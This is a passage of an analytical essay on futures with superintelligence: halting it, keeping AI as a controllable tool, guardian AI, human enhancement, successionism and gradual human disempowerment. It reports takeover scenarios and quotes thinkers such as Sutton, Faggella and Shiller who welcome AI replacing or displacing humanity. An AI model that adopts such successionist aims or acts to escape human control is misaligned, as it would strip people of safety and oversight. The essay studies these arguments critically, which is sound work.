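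The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That makes it easier to sign, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence of what future the signatory wants. A person could sign it while hoping to live beside a safe superintelligence in 2040, to upload their brain, or to see neither happen.

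In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) raises an objection to advanced AI that would apply even if alignment were solved. He worries most about systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. Such a system might treat people well, he writes, "but the future would belong to it, not us". In *The choice before us*, from the same work, he says that even in the best case machines would think, plan and decide for people, who would become "spoiled children". He shares Musk's worry about benign AI leaving people behind, but Musk wants to help people keep up, while Aguirre sees "no need to build AI with which we can't compete".

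In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre concedes that stopping would delay cures for many diseases. He argues that rushing is riskier than waiting, because people can still get any enormous benefit of superintelligence later, whereas a failed attempt might end everything. This argument is strong when the risk of catastrophe is substantial, but he says only that "almost everyone" would still get the benefits. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so a delay of several decades would exclude a great many.

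### AI as a tool under human authority

Most people who want to stop short of superintelligence would still build a lot of AI. Aguirre calls the permitted kind "Tool AI". It may have one or two of his three dangerous properties, but not all of them at a high level. For example, a program that plays Go better than any human is highly capable but narrow, so it poses little threat to human control. He expects people to get nearly everything they want from such tools.

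He also gives an unusually exact account of what control would require. People must be closely involved in what a system does and must not hand over the important decisions. When a system acts on its own, its developers must guarantee limits on what it can do. By a guarantee he means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other fields where failures kill people. He hopes developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically, for example, that a person can always shut a system down.

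Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, uses the word "superintelligence" for something similar. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes "a subordinate, controllable AI" built for particular fields, with real limits on its autonomy. His main example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, compared with about 20% for human doctors. He wants humanity to stay "at the top of the food chain". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

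Suleyman admits he has never met anyone with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system that keeps getting smarter than they are, which they would have to do "in perpetuity". He also says that less safe systems may develop faster. If so, a company that restricts its own AI could lose to one that does not, and the tool plan would need an enforceable limit on everyone. He seems to accept such a limit, at least in principle, because he signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which would prohibit superintelligence until it meets conditions much like those of the October 2025 statement. Presumably he does not think the prohibition would cover the specialised systems his own team is building.

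Governments have started to use the same language. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. One of its four guardrails is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The word "always" makes Burnham's principle stronger than the Statement on Superintelligence, whose prohibition could end once its conditions are met.

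Announcing such a principle is much easier than carrying it out. Britain's own AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). This weakens the case for the tool plan if developers keep making AI more powerful, and supports limiting how powerful they make it.

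### A guardian that leaves people free

The remaining plan is to have the AI protect people. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Hinton's motherly AI is a more recent version. Tegmark's twelve scenarios include a "Protector God", which looks after people but intervenes so discreetly that many doubt it exists. Even Aguirre allows that humanity might one day choose to build "wise and powerful benefactors", provided that people decide together and first learn how to do it safely.

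Some advocates of a halt therefore hope that a superintelligence will eventually protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares see a halt as protection while researchers work out how to build one that is truly aligned and stable, which could then protect people better.

A good guardian would prevent wars, plagues and hostile AI while letting people live as they liked. But it would have to stop anyone who tried to build a rival superintelligence with dangerous aims, so people would have to accept at least one permanent restriction. They would keep some influence only if they could revise the guardian's other rules or replace the guardian. Tegmark's Protector God gives people a feeling of control, which is not enough to pass the test Sienicki and Sienicki propose.

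### Why people need not earn protection

All three plans rest on the moral claim that a person's right to protection does not depend on being useful. Nearly everyone already accepts this in ordinary cases. A newborn produces nothing, and neither do many people who are very old or severely disabled, yet killing or neglecting them is as wrong as killing or neglecting a surgeon. If AI made everyone's work worthless, the rest of humanity would be in the same position and would have the same right to protection as before.

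In the 18th century, Immanuel Kant distinguished price from dignity. He argued that something has a price if an equivalent can take its place, while a person has dignity, which has no equivalent. An employer who replaces a translator with software has found an equivalent only for the translator's work.

The argument can also apply to influence, not just safety. Many countries once limited the vote to people who owned property or could read, and later abandoned those tests. One common justification for abandoning them is that people who must live under a government's decisions are entitled to a share in making them, whether or not they are experts on policy. If that is right, people do not forfeit their share when an AI becomes better at governing, and nobody should have to get a brain implant to keep it.

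Not everyone in the pro-human movement separates dignity from usefulness so clearly. In a supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, writes that work is "an essential element of human dignity". If this means that people who don't work have less dignity, it is a dangerous premise for anyone who expects AI to do most of the work. A more charitable reading is that it is a claim about what makes a life go well. Workers may need jobs for self-respect and companionship, even though their right to protection doesn't depend on being employed.

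The moral argument shows what people are owed, but an unaligned AI might not care what it owes anyone. The argument also doesn't establish that humans rank above AI, so Suleyman goes further when he writes that "humans matter more than AI". Defenders of protection who say that a person's moral claims don't depend on usefulness or intelligence need to explain what they do depend on. If the answer is the capacity to feel or to have interests, some future AI might have it too.

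### Institutions instead of competitive strength

Buterin and Ball doubt that unaltered humans could hold their place for long against much more capable systems. Defenders of protection reply that people usually keep what they have through law, rather than by being stronger than everyone who might take it. A pensioner doesn't have to outcompete a property developer who wants to knock down her house, because she legally owns it and other people enforce the law. On this view, protection can last as long as the institutions behind it do, however large the gap in ability between humans and AI becomes.

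Aguirre points out that governments have already restricted profitable or militarily useful technologies, including nuclear weapons, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. The last example is a problem for advocates of enhancement, because humanity may have more practice at restricting changes to people than at restricting AI.

The most detailed plan for such an institution comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains how it would work:

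- Nobody could train an AI with more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times as many.
- Owners of more than 16 advanced AI chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into monitored facilities.
- A joint technical body would inspect those facilities, track the production of chips and restrict research into more efficient training. Without limits on research, better methods would gradually let people build dangerous AI with less computing power.
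- Signatories could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

The drafters borrowed many of these provisions from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. They also provided for revising the rules through a review conference every three years and amendments by consensus. This matters for the argument about permanence because an institution that cannot adapt to new technology is unlikely to last.

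The treaty also shows how much would have to go right for institutions to protect people. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, although the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. MIRI presents the agreement as a way to gain "breathing room". The pensioner's house is safe partly because judges, police and voters are people much like her, who expect to grow old themselves. Institutions might not work as well if AI systems did most of the judging and policing. The argument does show that weakness alone does not doom people, but they would have to build the institutions while they still had the power to do so.

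### A dilemma for enhancement

Defenders of protection also argue that enhancement, however quickly it improves, would do nothing for human safety if someone built a superintelligence far more powerful than anything else in the world. If the superintelligence were well aligned, it would keep people safe whether or not they had enhanced themselves. If it were badly aligned, it would have no reason to let them become strong enough to threaten its plans, and it could stop them while they were still weak.

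Linking brains to an AI does not avoid the problem of aligning it. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "trivial" to use brain-computer interfaces to align an AI that is already aligned. If the AI is not aligned, an interface would give it direct access to people's brains, which *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* describes as a fundamental problem with the idea.

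A little arithmetic helps to show what the dilemma assumes. Let *a* be the chance that the most powerful AI is well aligned, *g* the chance that people are safe if it is, and *b* the chance that they are safe if it is not. Then:

P(safe) = *a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × *b*.

According to the dilemma, *g* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0, whatever people do to themselves. Suppose *a* is 60%, *g* is 95% and *b* is 5%. People then have a 59% chance of being safe. If enhancement doubled *b*, the chance of surviving a badly aligned AI, to 10%, their chance of being safe would rise only to 61%. If enhancement instead raised *a*, the chance of alignment, to 80%, their chance of being safe would rise to 77%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who wants to defend enhancement on safety grounds should probably look for a way to affect *a*, or give a reason why *b* could be much higher.

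One reason *b* might be higher is that there may be no single most powerful AI. Technology leaders disagree about whether there should be one. FAI's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, contrasts Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who want power over AI spread among individuals, with a more centralising camp around Anthropic. If many AI systems with different aims held each other in check, none could simply stop people from growing stronger, and some might want enhanced humans as allies.

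This reply weakens the dilemma, which assumes a clear winner, but it does not obviously favour enhancement. Rival AI systems might make agreements that leave people out, as great powers have often done with small countries. If a balance of power does protect people, it might protect unaltered people too. Aguirre, for example, wants everyone to have a loyal AI assistant with a legal duty to put its user's interests first, which would give people some of the benefits of a balance of power without changing their brains. Enhancement would matter only where a human ally needed to contribute something that an assistant could not.

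A better reply is that enhancement could come first and raise *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares support this approach, although they flatly deny in If Anyone Builds It's *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that enhanced people could keep up with unrestrained AI. They want researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, because such people might notice their own errors reliably enough to solve alignment. They also call humans "pre-aligned" in If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, because humans share basic motivations and can usually understand one another's reasoning.

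Another supporter of this plan, tsvibt (2025), argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and that it would be a strange coincidence if their present level of intelligence were the best one. Making them more intelligent would therefore probably reduce the risk. The first premise is questionable, since a less intelligent humanity might have taken another century to invent AI. More intelligent people could also build dangerous AI sooner, so the argument is stronger if a halt is already in place.

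Yudkowsky and Soares insist on that condition. They think a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades, so the plan could not succeed during a race between AI companies. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly requires that enhanced brains arrive before human-level AI. The reply therefore avoids the dilemma only if people are enhanced before it applies, and it relies on the kind of halt that defenders of protection already want. It also supports something narrower than the third path, because a few hundred brilliant volunteers could solve alignment for everybody while the rest of humanity stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that such a group might try to seize power, and suggest choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution.

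The dilemma is weakest against people who want more than safety. It shows at most that they would not need enhancement to be safe under a well-aligned AI. They might still want to understand and take part in the decisions that shape their lives, and Aguirre's remark about spoiled children suggests that he would sympathise. A well-aligned AI might satisfy this wish by leaving some decisions to human votes, explaining its reasoning patiently, or helping those who wanted to enhance themselves to do it slowly and safely.

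People would then have influence because the AI allowed it. Citizens of a democracy are in a somewhat similar position with their own army, which could overthrow the government but chooses not to, and they still regard their votes as real. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers are also citizens, and a coup needs many of them to agree. Still, it suggests that power held by permission can be worth having if the permission is reliable enough. Enhancement under an aligned AI would then be optional, since no emergency would force anyone into it.

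### Pets, museum pieces and purpose

Critics of protection often say that protected humans would be pets, as Buterin does, or museum pieces. A pet may have a very good life, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds, and it has no way to object. The museum comparison is a different complaint, about being useless, because a museum piece is safe only as something nobody uses.

The first complaint is fair to some kinds of protection but not others. If people stopped short of building superintelligence, or kept AI as a tool, they would have no owner. Under a guardian AI, they would resemble pets to the extent that they could not refuse its decisions, leave its care or change its rules. Enforceable rights might remove that resemblance, but good treatment alone would not.

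The second complaint is about purpose, and Nick Bostrom examines it at length in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. He assumes that AI is safe, its benefits are widely shared and human work is no longer needed. Losing paid work is the shallower part of the problem, because retired people and children show that a life without a job can be full, and a society could teach people to enjoy leisure. The deeper part is that technology might also remove the practical reasons for what people do in their free time. A pill could keep them healthy without exercise, and a machine could put a skill directly into their brains without study. Even a devoted parent might find that a robot did some of the parenting better.

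Bostrom offers several lines of defence. Life could still contain a great deal of pleasure and experiences that are valuable in themselves, such as appreciating beauty. People could do things for the sake of doing them. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. Carrying the ball would be easier, but using clubs is part of the purpose they have adopted. Other purposes come from culture and from relationships with other people. If your friend wants *you* to write the speech for her wedding, an AI that writes a better one has not done what she asked. The same is true of keeping a promise or honouring a family tradition.

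This is a good answer to the claim that people without useful work would have nothing to live for. It gives less support to protecting humans *as they are*, because Bostrom's utopians can reshape their own minds, for instance by removing their capacity for boredom. Unaltered people would have to rely on the older remedies. Those may be enough for a normal human lifespan, but perhaps not for one that medicine had extended to a thousand years.

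People can also have purpose without influence. Under Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator", a person could live happily with golf, friends and wedding speeches but be unable to change any of the dictator's rules.

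## The case for accepting AI as humanity's successor

Supporters of succession think that protecting humans or changing them would only delay their replacement by AI. They doubt that laws or treaties can hold AI back for centuries, and they expect that if humans merge with AI, the human part will shrink until it makes no difference. Many also think the replacement could be good.

Predicting that humans will fade out is different from judging that this would be acceptable. Everyone dies eventually, but hardly anyone takes that as a reason to die sooner. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a man at one of the big AI labs who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he saw no way to stop it and thought it much better than everyone dying. The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the value judgement without relying on the prediction,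 since he recommends extinction, which would have little point if it were going to happen anyway. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes his view that once the resources that support people could support artificial creatures with better lives, people should "engineer our extinction".

### From "mind children" to a "worthy successor"

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its modern form in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected people to benefit from intelligent machines for a while and then fade away, as aged parents do. In a passage quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he writes that human genes, after four billion years of competition, "have finally outsmarted themselves", and that the machines, "the children of our minds", would flourish afterwards.

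Comparing AI to children supports both the prediction that it will succeed humanity and the judgement that this would be good, because children usually outlive their parents and parents are usually glad of it. But most people have no part in building AI, so they would not be its parents. Parents also don't normally expect their children to push them out of existence. Yet according to Truthdig, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), calls succession inevitable, says that AI may "displace us from existence", and concludes that people should not resist.

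Others have expressed sympathy more loosely. The astrophysicist Martin Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone to artificial minds that design their own successors, according to The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. In October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). Altman had used the same image in 2017 to describe the fate he hoped humans would avoid by merging with AI. Many readers took Musk to be endorsing the replacement of humans, though he didn't say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards.

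Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj and hosts *The Trajectory*, has done more than most to turn this sympathy into a programme. In June 2025 he gathered about 100 guests in a $30 million San Francisco mansion for a symposium called "Worthy Successor". The event was not about AI "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity", according to his invitation, as quoted in an account reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

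Faggella predicts that humanity "would be attenuated", meaning that people would fade out, fairly soon after AI reaches general human-level ability, as Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. Faggella doubts that people will have much control over the process, but hopes they can arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

Whether he thinks replacing humans would be good depends on what replaces them. He says a worthy successor would exceed all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". It would also be so good that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" determine the future of life. He imagines it populating galaxies and exploring parts of space that people don't yet understand.

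The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three qualities, which is doubtful. Resisting every antibiotic makes a bacterium better at surviving but not more morally valuable, and a brilliant fraudster is no more valuable than an honest person of average intelligence. The "gladly prefer" test avoids this problem because it depends on what people would choose, but Faggella then has to decide whose choice counts. Presumably no successor would pass if Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, had a veto. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he told a Worthy Successor symposium that AI could be "just a tool for us".

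*Alignment and succession*, an essay on LessWrong, separates two views that Faggella's criteria combine. Control successionists think AI rather than people should steer the future, although people might still be alive. Experiential successionists think a universe containing only AI could be at least as good as one with people in it. Someone who wants AI to govern because it would be incorruptible could still be horrified by a world without humans.

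The essay also argues against reducing all value to one quantity that AI could have more of. One standard mathematical measure of complexity is highest for random noise, and valuing entropy would make a cloud of gas the ideal universe. The essay treats Faggella's "potentia" as another such reduction. One reader objected that a better version of Faggella's idea would value the growing complexity of life while respecting individuals, so it wouldn't turn everything into noise.

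*Alignment and succession* compares successionists with someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener than real ones. Another reader replied that this makes the case too easy, and described a forest with enormous climbable trees, fireflies and no mosquitoes, which would be an improvement. The reply is fair, since it would be strange if nothing could be better than what exists now. But people would still be around to climb those trees, while experiential successionists have to show that a world can be better when the people who might have enjoyed it are gone.

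### Hanson's argument from drifting values

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has the most developed argument for treating advanced AI as humanity's offspring, and it starts from how human values have changed. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases conversations in which Hanson argues that values have always drifted under competition, because successful cultures grow and others copy them. Foragers became farmers and took on farmers' values, such as obedience. As societies grew rich, people partly returned to foragers' values at home while still obeying a hierarchy at work. Reasoned argument played little part in these changes. Hanson lists changes that would have dismayed many people in the ancient world, including the abandonment of their gods, less respect for elders, and putting romance before duty to family.

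Competition would continue without AI, so unaltered human descendants would also come to differ greatly from people today. To answer Hanson, anyone who can accept strange human descendants would therefore need to explain why equally strange AI would be worse.

He also expects AI to be less strange than most people fear. Companies want to sell AI that fits into human jobs, and the easiest way to do that is to make it behave as though it shares human values. He thinks children acquire their values in much the same way, under pressure to act as if they already had them. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he adds that AIs are inheriting nearly everything they can from human culture.

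As his last step, Hanson argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are later things that it causes, that resemble it, and that tend to cause more of the same. Inheritance can happen through culture as well as DNA. Under this definition, AIs would literally be descendants of the people whose culture they carry. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones, so Hanson thinks people should indulge AI.

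Hanson's definition of "descendant" supports his case less than he suggests. He accepts that when a kicked pebble knocks other pebbles along, those pebbles are technically descendants too, although not very valuable ones. To say which descendants deserve indulgence, he has to add that they should inherit many features, need support, be likely to spread, and do little harm to other descendants. An AI that killed people's children would badly fail the last condition. AI would also share the planet with living people, which would make it a rival as well as a descendant, and Hanson himself says evolved creatures are wary of rivals. A reader added that instinct and tradition lead people to care about their biological offspring, and that broadening the word "descendant" does not extend this feeling to machines.

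Hanson also accepts drift because he fears what people would do to stop it. They would have to coordinate worldwide, keep their descendants from changing much, and probably stay in the solar system, since nobody could control colonists around another star. He thinks such a civilisation would slowly decay. The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive* describes his warning that today's civilisation is already losing its ability to adapt and will probably give way to something more adaptive. If he is right, a society that protected people by forbidding change would only delay their replacement.

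### The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, turned this argument against Yudkowsky and Soares on the day their book came out. In his summary, they argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. They also argue that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill people, and that it would probably have no joy or other valuable states of mind, because these are rare among possible minds.

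Hanson objects that this argument would also apply to our human descendants, whom natural selection and culture will change in unpredictable ways. If we can't predict what they will want, and they will be much more powerful than we are, the argument implies that they will kill everyone weaker and have no joy in their lives. Few people believe this about their great-great-grandchildren. Hanson also doubts that joy is as rare as the argument assumes, that we can learn nothing from an AI's training about what it will want later, and that people can influence AI only at the start.

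The objection works only if AI training and human inheritance are similarly unpredictable. Children learn their culture with brains that evolution has already shaped, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they call humans "pre-aligned". Hanson answers that human culture makes people very pliable too. Some values have changed enormously, but parents in every known culture have loved their children, which suggests that culture can change people only so far.

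His doubt about prediction prompted an exchange under a repost of the essay. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gave animals crude detectors for useful things like sugar, and new products can set those detectors off. If so, researchers might predict similar failures in AI. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. Both may be right, in which case researchers could foresee some of an AI's odd desires and miss others that matter just as much.

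Some defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares told Hanson that AI differs because it would change values much faster. He replied that he isn't sure why clock time should matter rather than the number of events the creatures involved experience. Clock time matters a great deal to people alive now, because they would live through a change that takes five years but not one that takes five centuries.

### Does past drift justify future drift?

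Katja Grace, an AI researcher, challenged Hanson to say what he would not accept. In Lantz's paraphrase, she thinks values that serve some further purpose change a lot, while core values, like enjoying one's experiences, have changed much less. She wouldn't care about a future in which a process without experience kept making a number larger. Hanson replied that developers could add experience to AI cheaply, and that customers who cared about it would pay extra. Grace suspected that people might prefer servants who felt nothing. If she is right, companies would have a commercial reason to leave out experience, which is what she most wants to keep.

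Hanson also pressed Grace on how general her values were. Someone might accept losing a song if hip hop survives, losing hip hop if music survives, or even losing music if something equally rich replaces it. He could find no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. This seems right to me as far as it goes, since not knowing exactly why music matters is hardly a reason to risk losing it.

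The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Hanson's charge that people who fear AI are "othering" it, or treating it as an enemy because it is different. Carlsmith grants that people have often made this mistake, but points out that some differences justify fear, such as a neighbour's willingness to murder. He thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI will have humanlike values from the claim that companies will train it to fit into the economy. Hanson also assumes that laws will keep restraining AI after it holds most of the hard power.

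Carlsmith finds Hanson's claims about human drift more interesting. If they are true, and the values of future humans would horrify us even after full reflection, then caring about the future seems to give us a reason to influence it more rather than to relax about AI.

Hanson might reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. But almost anyone is glad that they were created rather than someone with different values. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad too. Carlsmith's test is whether the Greeks would approve of our values after reflection. A good enough argument might have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, which would make its abolition progress by his own standards. But Hanson can't easily use this example because he thinks reasoning has had little to do with changes in values.

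Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling future generations. In The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, his candidate for the successor to today's humanity is a whole civilisation that has become wiser with AI's help. A commenter on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* suggests that such a civilisation might begin by learning to judge which changes are good. Hanson fears that people will forbid change forever, but the commenter argues that they could spend far more than the next ten years learning this and still have most of a billion years left to make the changes.

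### The charge of pro-extinctionism

Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Some writers who say they oppose human extinction count posthuman successors as "human", so they oppose only final extinction. Their promises to save "humanity" may therefore not include people alive today.

The 2026 Vox report defines successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks this definition is too narrow. Torres also calls people pro-extinctionist if they want posthumans to be transformed versions of today's humans, and names Altman as an example. Torres accepts that someone could want posthumans to live beside ordinary people, but considers this totally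 implausible because ordinary people would be useless and would use up resources.

The charge plainly fits Shiller, who recommends extinction, and it fits Sutton fairly well. It is less fair to those who want coexistence. Torres may be right that posthumans would not keep ordinary people around, but that prediction doesn't show that anyone wants this to happen. The label is also a poor guide to what people would do next. It groups Faggella with Yudkowsky, who once said he would trade humanity for wonderful successors if that were the only way to get them, and a reliable one, but who now campaigns for a halt to superintelligence.

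### Why should the successors come from human bodies?

People who recommend adaptation accept that their descendants may have very different bodies, minds and values. If large change is inevitable and acceptable, successionists can ask why the changed beings must descend from human bodies. A machine built from scratch might be wiser and kinder than an uploaded human mind.

One answer appeals to lineage. *Why I am not a successionist* compares the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. The chimps have reason to complain, even if llamas run the world better. But the example is persuasive partly because the llamas sterilise the chimps. A reader of *Alignment and succession* felt no more attachment to humans living 10,000 years from now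 than to an AI civilisation, and the llama story doesn't show that this reader is mistaken.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, that a galaxy full of people with the values of China in 2000 BC would be mostly fine, because physical, biological humans adapt to their circumstances in fairly consistent ways. This argument favours human descendants over AI, but it weakens as people alter their brains. It gives little support to uploading or deep merging, which would remove the biology the argument depends on.

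The adapters' best answer is that people who already exist have an interest in living through the change themselves. Two futures could contain identical wise and happy beings in the year 2300. In one, people alive today gradually became those beings. In the other, a company built them while people slowly died out. The final populations are the same, but in the first future billions of people got to continue their lives, learn new things and see what happened next. Similarly, a school could improve its exam results by replacing its pupils with cleverer ones, but this wouldn't help the pupils it expelled.

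Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, gives an example of such continuity. A woman who gets a brain implant for dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows ageing, is still someone's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Hughes, a longtime advocate of enhancement, admits that it makes no cosmic difference whether humans or machines win. He would consider citizenship for machine minds as they earned people's trust, but he argues that admitting new beings to the moral community doesn't require letting them kill or subjugate those already in it.

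This answer doesn't depend on human bodies being special. Even the reader who cared nothing for lineage wanted to go on existing. The answer also explains why speed matters, since a fast replacement would cut short the lives of people who had plans. Shiller could reply that enough happy artificial creatures would outweigh those people's loss. That reply works only if creating a happy being can compensate for ending someone's life, and most people would reject this idea if the new beings were human babies.

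The appeal to existing people's interests is weaker against a slow and gentle succession. If people lived out long lives, chose to have fewer children and left the world to AI, nobody would die early, and the last generation might be content. Existing people's interests would then give no reason to insist that beings in the distant future have human ancestors. The appeal also depends on whether someone who is uploaded or deeply merged with AI remains the same person. And it supports protection as well as adaptation, because someone who wants to see the next century could do so without changing if medicine kept them healthy and nobody displaced them.

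## Whether humans can stay protected once they are no longer needed

People alive today could live on without changing as long as nobody displaced them. Defenders of protection expect laws and institutions to prevent displacement. Critics answer that institutions have treated people well largely because they needed people's work, and that AI will remove this need. People would still have a moral claim to protection, since that claim never depended on their usefulness, but governments could ignore it more easily once a general strike was no longer a threat.

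Several good replies to the critics explain how people could stay fed and housed, but include little about how people would keep any influence over what happens.

### Why societies have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest case that people could lose their place in society even if no AI ever rebelled. The first of its six claims is that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want. Shops sell food that people like, and most governments would rather have healthy citizens than sick ones. But nothing guarantees this. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave North Korea as a counterexample in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He argued that if North Koreans had almost any say, they would have changed their government long ago.

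Kulveit and colleagues next argue that people have two ways to keep these systems working in their interests. They deliberately influence them by voting, choosing what to buy and complaining. They also influence them without trying, because the systems depend on their labour and thought. For example, a government that lets its workers starve loses taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this unintended influence because no society has ever been without it.

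The argument depends mostly on the third claim. If machines do the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens too. A customer without wages has little to spend, and a voter who cannot strike has less to back up the vote. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the hard part of a coup today is convincing the soldiers. If somebody announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can phone soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. Whoever controls the software of a robot army would control the army without having to convince any soldiers.

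The fourth claim is that AI will also make existing bad incentives more effective. Duvenaud's example is clickbait, which viewers regret watching and producers know is poor. Giving every producer a loyal AI would not help, because anyone who made something more worthwhile would still lose their audience. The fifth claim is that losses in one area speed losses in the others, because money buys influence over laws, laws determine who can make money, and culture affects whether anyone objects. The conclusion is that people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps eventually unable to keep themselves alive.

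The word "gradual" may suggest more time than people would have. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with the usual takeover stories. By October 2026, researchers were saying that the time to prepare was now, according to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*.

Duvenaud also argues from history that Western states have treated their people well for the last 200 or 300 years because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours. The timing fits, since mass democracy spread alongside industry and office work. But literacy, religious movements and mass armies spread in the same centuries, and campaigners for the vote had their own reasons. The need for workers probably helped democracy spread,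 but that does not show that democracy would collapse without it.

### Would well-aligned AI prevent it?

Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI could help a small group seize power, is sceptical. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of the story rely on either misaligned AI or a few humans taking power from the rest. If officials have AI that does what they want, they should be able to notice that they are losing influence and adjust the AI's goals. In *Also very rough response*, a discussion of his post, he also asks why the three areas should make one another worse, since they serve people fairly well now and each might help keep the others doing so.

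Duvenaud agrees that good advice from AI is the best reason for hope but doubts it would be enough. Many people could see the First World War coming and still failed to prevent it. He also told 80,000 Hours that governments are unlikely to let citizens have AI that would help them organise an effective protest against the government. Officials might keep the fully loyal systems for themselves and give everyone else a restricted version.

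Kulveit replies to Davidson that "aligned" leaves open whom the AI serves. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested in the same discussion that powerful people might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they stay rich for a hundred years and then their AI does as it pleases. Once some had accepted it, others would need to do the same to keep up.

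Davidson's objection shows that alignment would help a great deal, but it is less comforting for most people, who would still lose their power if a few humans ended up with all of it. He is right that the links between the economy, culture and the state could work in either direction. They would amplify whatever change came first, so it matters whether AI pushes one of the three strongly against ordinary people.

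Culture is the least certain of the three. Davidson accepts that cultures have always had to keep their members productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint will disappear once AI does the work. He is less worried about the result because he expects people to own the AI that produces culture and to prefer culture that is good for them. Kulveit answers that money gives people less control over culture than this assumes. Anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money influence American political debate and even Elon Musk's views.

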